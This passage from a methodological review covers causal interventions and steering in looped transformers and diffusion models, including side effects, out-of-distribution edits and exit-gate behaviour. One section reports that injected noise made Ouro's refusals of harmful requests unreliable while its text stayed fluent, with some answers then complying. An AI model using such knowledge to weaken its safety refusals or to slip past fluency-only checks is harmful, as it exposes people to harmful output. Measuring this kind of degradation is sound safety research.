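| The instrument can't read the content | Try a different kind of readout |
| Later iterations rebuilt the content | Read it just after the edit and again in every later iteration |
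| The ablation was too narrow | Remove more directions, with an equally large control |
| The information had already moved | Edit earlier, or at more tokens |
| The experiment was too small | Check that it can detect an effect of known size |

In Ouro's second loop, removing one direction had no effect, but removing ten broke most answers. The network may have rebuilt what was removed, the ablation may have been too narrow, or both.

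A model may contain the relevant information and still be unable to use it. Wang and Reid gave Huginn passages and asked who had written them. They could read the passage's language from Huginn's state every time the question made it relevant, compared with 62% of the time otherwise, but Huginn answered none of the eight questions correctly. Editing the language in that state to see whether Huginn names a different author would be pointless, because Huginn didn't name the correct author to begin with.

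Readouts also have limits. When Wang and Reid asked models to remember lists of words, their first method found an average of 2.4 words in Ouro, 1.8 in Huginn and 0.7 in Qwen. A second method found 4.9, 3.6 and 2.0. Only the method had changed, so these counts don't reliably show how much each model remembers. It would also be strange if Qwen, with 27 billion parameters, really remembered the fewest words. Both methods rely on the Jacobian lens, which measures how a state affects a later output, so neither can detect a concept that the model is holding for later but that doesn't yet affect the next token. A probe trained on examples with and without the concept might detect it.

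An edit can also have no effect because the model has already copied the information elsewhere. If an early layer copies the useful part of the written reasoning to other tokens, patching the reasoning tokens in a later layer changes nothing. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues found an average score of zero for Qwen3-4B across all 36 layers, but they acknowledge that a low score at one layer need not mean that the model bypassed its reasoning altogether. Loops give information more chances to move. By Ouro's third loop, the answer token has already had two loops in which to read a fact elsewhere in the prompt.

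An experiment with too few random directions cannot give a positive result. With n random directions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). Luo and colleagues first drew 100 directions for each of their three comparisons, so the lowest p-value after correcting for three comparisons was 3/101, or about 0.03. Their threshold was 0.01, so no steering direction could have passed. With 320 directions, the lowest corrected p-value is 3/321, or about 0.009. They recommend that, before accepting a null result, researchers test directions with a known cosine to the real one to find out how close a direction must be for the experiment to detect it.

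### Could the network have reached the edited state by itself?

An edit can pass all the checks above and still work through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. This matters less if the aim is only to control the model, but it undermines claims about how the model works without the edit.

Requiring that some prompt produce exactly the edited state would be too strict. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under fairly general assumptions, almost no steered state passes this test. Activations vary continuously, but prompts are countable, so a shifted activation will almost surely miss every point that a prompt can reach. Even a vector built to hit such a point at one token will almost surely miss at the next. Mishra and colleagues studied ordinary language models, and their counting argument doesn't carry over directly to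 Huginn or image diffusion, where the random starting state can also vary continuously.

A more useful test measures how far the edited state is from natural ones. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) did this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* for three common methods: adding a difference of averages, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and patching a learned subspace. They used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. With all three methods, edited states were farther from natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other.

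Such a departure can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input by W, and Wv = 0, adding v makes no difference to the result. To show how it can mislead, Grant and colleagues built a tiny network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is above zero. Each unit outputs zero unless its weighted input passes a threshold. They added the average difference between A and B to two examples of B. The last row below isn't in their paper but follows from their weights:

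| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example of A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second example of A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either example of B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both edits change the class to A, as intended, but the first does so through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. The first edit could therefore behave differently in another context. In an extended version of the network, a context change that would normally have no effect moves the edited input to a third class.

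Grant and colleagues suggest checking whether the effect survives when the edited state is moved to the nearest mixture of natural A states. Here it disappears, and they take this as confirmation that the unnatural state caused the effect. But the last row shows that the mixture fails to count as A, even though both of the states it combines do. The check would also reject the second edit, which uses the same unit as a natural A. Comparing edited states with real recorded states and checking which units are active avoids this problem.

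*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, measures how far a patched activation lies from the average of natural ones, relative to how much they vary in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). By default it flags distances above 2, which for a single number means two standard deviations. But a typical vector of 2,048 independently varying numbers lies at a distance of about √2048, or 45, so the default would flag it too. The threshold should therefore come from the distances of natural activations that were recorded at the same layer and iteration and weren't used to estimate the average and spread.

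Another useful check is to compare the size of the edit with the change the model makes by itself. Shih and colleagues steered Qwen to put verbs into the past tense and Llama to translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's own states with and without a correct demonstration of the task. They produced 54% and 82% of the effect of patching in the natural states through all the remaining layers. Steering at the natural size and copying in the natural state at one layer both had almost no effect. Shih and colleagues picked these two cases because steering worked well in them, so we don't know how common such oversized edits are.

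Edits can sometimes stay closer to natural states without losing their effect. In a synthetic test, Grant and colleagues trained an intervention to match the average of the natural states that had the intended values. The distance between edited and natural states fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the intervention still worked more than 99% of the time. It also transferred better to classes it had not been trained on. In a looped model, one should measure this distance again after each later iteration, since the loop may return an unnatural state to the normal range or carry it further away.

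### A worked checklist

Suppose a researcher asks Ouro 100 questions about the capitals of countries that the prompt only describes. At layer 30 of the second loop, the researcher swaps the country for another, and in 60 cases the model answers with the new country's capital. The results in this table are invented:

| Check | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Zero dose, then the state before and after each firing of layer 30 | Zero dose changes nothing. The full edit acts only at virtual layer 78. | The edit is in the right place. |
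| An unrelated word and a random vector with natural covariance, at doses that disturb other prompts equally | The new capital appears in 2 and 4 cases. | The effect depends on the direction. |
| The new country's rank after loops 2, 3 and 4, and the same swap with a question about language | The country stays readable in 55 of the 60 successes. The language changes to match in 50. | Later loops use the new country, so the edit did more than insert a capital. |
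| The 40 failures | The model gets 15 wrong without an edit. In 20, the old country is back by loop 3. Five have no clear cause. | Leave out every question the unedited model gets wrong, and repeat the swap in loops 3 and 4. |
| Distance from natural states about the new country | The edited states are farther out than 99% of natural ones. | Try a smaller dose before claiming that Ouro normally finds capitals this way. |

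## How should side effects be measured?

An edit can cause the intended change and still alter other things. Suppose a researcher replaces Italy with France in the middle of an Ouro run, and the model answers "Paris" as planned. The edit may also change the output by making the rest of the answer clumsier. It may change the course of the run by delaying the point at which the model settles on "Paris" from the second loop to the fourth. Or it may lengthen the run by making the model do an extra loop before stopping.

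Checking only the final text can miss a delay or an extra loop, because runs that take different paths can end in the same words. Olszowiec and colleagues ran an unedited Ouro-2.6B for six loops and found that its most likely next token stopped changing at loop 1.4 on average. An edit could delay that point by two loops without changing the final text, but the text could change if the model ran for fewer loops.

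### Attributes that nobody steered

When Zhou and colleagues steered one attribute of a text, they also measured how much the others changed. Their interference score is the average absolute change in a classifier's confidence for the non-target attributes, in percentage points. For example, if steering towards sport raises confidence in positive sentiment by 20 points and lowers confidence in formality by 10, the score is 15. Taking absolute values keeps opposite changes from cancelling but hides their direction, so the signed changes are worth reporting too.

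In MDLM, interference reached 57 points with uniform steering and 33 with the adaptive schedule, which concentrates the dose where an attribute forms. Even 33 points is a large side effect. In the other three models, the adaptive schedule's advantage was smaller or reversed. The comparison used each schedule's own best dose, so the two schedules may have achieved different levels of control.

Even an edit that does nothing would get a score above zero. The sentiment scores of MDLM's unsteered texts have a standard deviation of 39 points, so the mean scores of two batches of 200 such texts would differ by about 3 points on average. Comparing two unsteered batches would measure this difference directly.

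Some interference may come from the language rather than the edit, because positive texts tend to be more formal. One could check this by measuring how formal unsteered positive texts are. If steering towards a positive tone raises formality well beyond that level, the steering directions are probably responsible.

The number of SAE features matters as well. Zhou and colleagues steered sentiment at a fixed dose with different numbers of features:

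| Features steered | MDLM, positive | MDLM, formal | SEDD, positive | SEDD, formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 53.3% | 29.0% | 57.7% |
| 5 | 65.0% | 46.0% | 53.5% | 77.5% |
| 20 | 84.0% | 55.5% | 71.5% | 90.0% |
| 50 | 92.0% | 67.0% | 88.5% | 94.5% |

They chose 20 features for their main experiments and called the interference at that point modest. That description is reasonable for MDLM, but in SEDD formality rose by 32 points while sentiment, the target, rose by 43.

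### When bad text gets a good score

Repetitive text can score well on perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so ten tokens with a probability of 1/20 each have a perplexity of 20. If the text repeats those ten tokens four more times, and the scoring model gives each repeated token a probability of 90%, the perplexity falls to about 2.

Perplexity can improve while fluency gets worse. When Zhou and colleagues steered LLaDA's style during a limited period of the run, perplexity improved from 7.1 to 4.0, but the fluency rating fell from 3.56 to 1.94 out of 5. Across all the methods and doses they tried, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was +0.21 in LLaDA, compared with −0.77 to −0.88 in the other three models, where lower perplexity went with higher fluency.

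A perplexity limit can miss unusable text even when the correlation is strong. In Dream, where the correlation was −0.88, steering the topic during a limited period gave 100% control at a perplexity of 43, well under the limit of 100. Yet the fluency rating was 1.00, the lowest possible, which the rating guide reserves for gibberish or almost empty answers. The control score didn't reveal the problem either, because the topic classifier classified the text as sport with full confidence.

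Counting the distinct word pairs in a text would catch the repetition in LLaDA, where this measure had a correlation of 0.93 with fluency, but in MDLM the correlation was −0.06. It therefore makes sense to use at least two quality measures that fail in different ways, and to read some of the texts.

The fluency ratings came from a language model. Two of the researchers checked 100 of them and, after discussing their disagreements, accepted 73%. They accepted only 55% of the ratings of 3, the middle rating. They could see the model's rating when they judged it, which may have made them more likely to agree than if they had rated the texts blind.

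### Comparing methods at equal control or equal quality

A stronger intervention usually gives more control and worse text, so comparing two methods at arbitrary doses can be misleading. Suppose methods A and B give these invented results:

| Dose | A, control | A, perplexity | B, control | B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 20 | 50% | 18 |
| Medium | 80% | 30 | 80% | 24 |
| High | 96% | 70 | 90% | 40 |

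At the high dose, A has more control and B has better text, so neither is clearly better. We can compare them at matched control by interpolating between the doses to a level both can reach. At 85% control, for example, A has a perplexity of 42.5 and B has 32. We can also compare them at matched quality. At a perplexity of 30, for example, A has 80% control and B has about 84%.

Side effects should also be compared at matched control, by measuring how far the other attributes move when both methods reach 85% control. Zhou and colleagues compared quality this way but not interference.

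Comparing quality at every second percentage point of control gave 482 comparisons between adaptive and uniform steering. These came from only 28 pairs of curves, and neighbouring points on a curve are nearly the same, so the 482 comparisons are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. Counting the pairs of curves in which one schedule gives better quality at most points would be safer.

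A user may have to choose one dose for many purposes. For each model and schedule, Zhou and colleagues looked for the single dose that gave the most control over all seven combinations of attributes without failing the quality limit in any of them. In MDLM, using this dose instead of the best one for each combination reduced control by an average of 9.1 points under uniform steering and 0.6 points under adaptive steering. The largest reductions were 50.9 and 3.2 points, respectively. Uniform steering had to stay at a dose of 2 because higher doses failed the quality limit for at least one combination, while adaptive steering could use a dose of 20.

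Part of this difference may come from how the dose was measured. The adaptive schedule adds less total steering at the same nominal dose, so it may never have reached the strength at which it fails, even at 20, the highest dose tested. A fairer test would raise the dose until each schedule fails and compare them by total steering.

### Damage to related images

Removing a concept from an image model can damage other concepts, especially similar ones. *SAeUron* (2025) removes a concept with a sustained activation edit, suppressing the concept's SAE features at every denoising step. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) tested a range of removal methods and found that most had trouble with concepts that looked similar to the removed one or were related in meaning.

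A good way to measure this damage is to generate each image twice from the same prompt and random seed, once with the edit and once without. *ESSI* (2026) does this for 20 concepts and combines three scores: how often the target disappears, how often the other 19 objects remain recognisable, and how often the images of those other objects keep their style.

Averages like these can hide severe damage to one neighbour. If an edit removes dogs and also ruins every picture of a wolf, but leaves the other 18 objects alone, the score for other objects falls by only about 5 points. The average of all three scores falls by less than 2, provided the styles survive. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) scores close neighbours and unrelated concepts separately. A low score for neighbours alone points to local damage, while low scores for both suggest that the edit has harmed the model more broadly.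 Evaluators still need a way to choose the neighbours. *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge* (2025) uses another model to rank concepts by similarity to the target, so evaluators can check whether damage rises with similarity.

*Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) measures how removing German Shepherds from a model affects five other dog breeds, including the similar-looking Malinois. After the removal, a classifier recognised no German Shepherds in images made from prompts for that breed. It still recognised the other five breeds 77.76% of the time, compared with 75.28% for a rival method, FADE. Images of the five breeds also changed less, with an LPIPS distance from the original model's images of 0.057, compared with 0.079 for FADE.

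This comparison slightly favours the new method, but judging the damage requires comparing 77.76% with how often the classifier recognised the same breeds in the original model's images. A drop from 80% would mean the removal did little harm, while a drop from 95% would mean considerable harm.

Classifiers can also miss changes in an object's properties. In an example from *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), erasing "couch" made the couch's blue colour spread to a potted plant. A classifier that checks only for a potted plant would count this image as undamaged.

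### Fluent text is no safety check

One can track a looped model's run by recording how far the state moves at each iteration, how often the most likely token changes, and when it stops changing. As with amplification ratios, the runs with and without the intervention should process the same tokens.

The noise experiments by Olszowiec and colleagues show why these records are useful. Moderate noise made refusals unreliable in the carry loops, though most of their text stayed fluent. In Ouro-1.4B, where refusals became much rarer, attention also became more spread out and the hidden states less varied. A fluency check alone would have missed the loss of refusals.

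However, a lower refusal rate doesn't always mean that a model complies. Olszowiec and colleagues read the on-topic answers that no longer contained a refusal and found that only a minority followed the harmful request. In many others, the model apparently misread the request and answered a harmless question, or never reached an answer. Ouro's reasoning versions refused more often under the same noise, so a rise in refusals can also be a side effect.

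The model's own confidence is also a poor check. At noise levels that destroyed Ouro's answers, the average probability of its most likely token rose from about 0.8 to about 0.9.

Internal measurements can look normal even when the output is bad. LoopUS's state, for example, still settled under noise that made most of its answers wrong. Checking only the output or only the course of the run is not enough.

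### When an edit changes the number of loops

Ouro and LoopUS both use a learned exit gate to decide when to stop. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, describe a common rule for using it. If e(t) is the estimated probability of stopping after loop t, given that the run has got that far, the probability of stopping at exactly that point is

q(t) = e(t) · (1 − e(1)) · … · (1 − e(t−1)).

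The run ends once the sum q(1) + … + q(t) reaches a chosen threshold. For example, if e is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 after the first three loops, the sum is 0.10, 0.37 and then 0.75. With a threshold of 0.7, the model stops after loop 3. If an edit lowers the third value of e from 0.6 to 0.5, the sum reaches only 0.685 and the model runs a fourth loop.

An extra loop takes time and may change the answer. Popescu and colleagues tested Ouro-1.4B on school science questions. When the gate could stop the model early, it ran 2.53 loops on average, took 108 milliseconds per question and answered 82.4% correctly. When it always ran four loops, it took 171 milliseconds and answered 84.0% correctly. An edit that kept the gate from ever stopping the model would therefore make answers take 58% longer, but a test of accuracy alone might show only a small improvement.

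Olszowiec and colleagues found that noise affected the two models' gates in opposite ways. From the third loop onwards, 22% to 44% fewer of Ouro-2.6B's tokens had an exit probability above 0.5, so the model would tend to keep running. In LoopUS, 25% to 54% more tokens exceeded 0.5, so it would tend to stop earlier.

Ouro ran all six loops whatever its gate indicated, so these figures describe the gate's readings, not the length of the runs. Its noisy answers also differed from the clean ones, so the readings may reflect the different text as well as the disturbed state. A deliberate edit could have a quite different effect.

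To measure how much of an edit's effect comes from a change in stopping, one can compare the edited and unedited runs twice, first with both forced to exit after the same number of loops and then with the gate setting the number. Any difference in the edit's effect between the two comparisons comes from stopping earlier or later. Popescu and colleagues use such forced exits to evaluate a model's prediction after every loop, regardless of the gate.

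An early exit can also prevent part of an intervention. If the gate stops a run after loop 2, an edit planned for loop 3 never happens. The average effect then looks weaker even though the direction works as well as before.

An intervention can change the running time without changing the number of iterations, so reports should give both. In LLaDA, encoding and decoding with the SAEs raised the time per text from 0.83 to 1.25 seconds, while adding a plain vector took almost no extra time.

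### Why one run length is not enough

A dose that works well at one run length may be far too strong at another. Take the loop from earlier whose state is a single number, and suppose that someone adds the same amount at every iteration, with the dose chosen to give a total effect of 10 after 16 iterations. If the loop then runs for 32 iterations, the effect depends on the factor by which each iteration multiplies the state:

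| Factor per iteration | Effect after 16 iterations | Effect after 32 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.05 | 10 | 31.8 |

A test at 16 iterations can't distinguish these loops. Learned edits can also fail at longer runs. For example, the parity map helped on moderately long strings but did harm on longer ones.

Each test at a new number of loops needs an unedited run with the same number, because the model's performance may change with the loop count even without an edit. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro-1.4B for six loops, two more than it was trained with, its accuracy at predicting the next word of a prompt fell from a peak of 60.5% to 58.0%. Someone who compared an edited six-loop run with an unedited four-loop run would wrongly attribute this drop to the edit. Huginn showed no such decline over 16 iterations.

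A reasonable minimum would be to measure side effects at half and twice the original number of iterations. Shorter runs matter because a gate may stop the loop early, and because an edit made near the end of a long run may never be applied in a short one. In text diffusion, changing the number of steps also changes how many tokens the model commits at once.

### What to report

The table below lists what a study should report and compares it with the two sets of experiments that measured side effects in most detail:

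| Entry | What to report | Zhou and colleagues, text steering | Olszowiec and colleagues, noise in loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Size relative to the state at each iteration, and the total | Strength and weight at each step | Size relative to the starting state |
| Iterations affected | Every iteration at which the edit acted | Reported | Before the first loop only |
| Target effect | Change from an unedited run and from a random edit | Classifier confidence | None, because the noise had no target |
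| Quality | Two measures that fail differently, with sample texts | Perplexity, fluency and samples | Broken and on-topic answers, with samples |
| Unrelated abilities | Close and distant ones, at matched target effect | Other attributes, but **empty** for matched control | Refusals |
| Exit depth | Average and spread, plus results at a forced equal depth | Not applicable, because the number of steps was fixed | Gate readings, but **empty** for actual exits |
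| Longer runs | Edited and unedited results at twice the usual length | **Empty** | **Empty** |

For Ouro, exit depth would be the easiest missing measurement to add. The released model already includes the gate, so anyone who steers the model can record the gate's estimates during the same runs.
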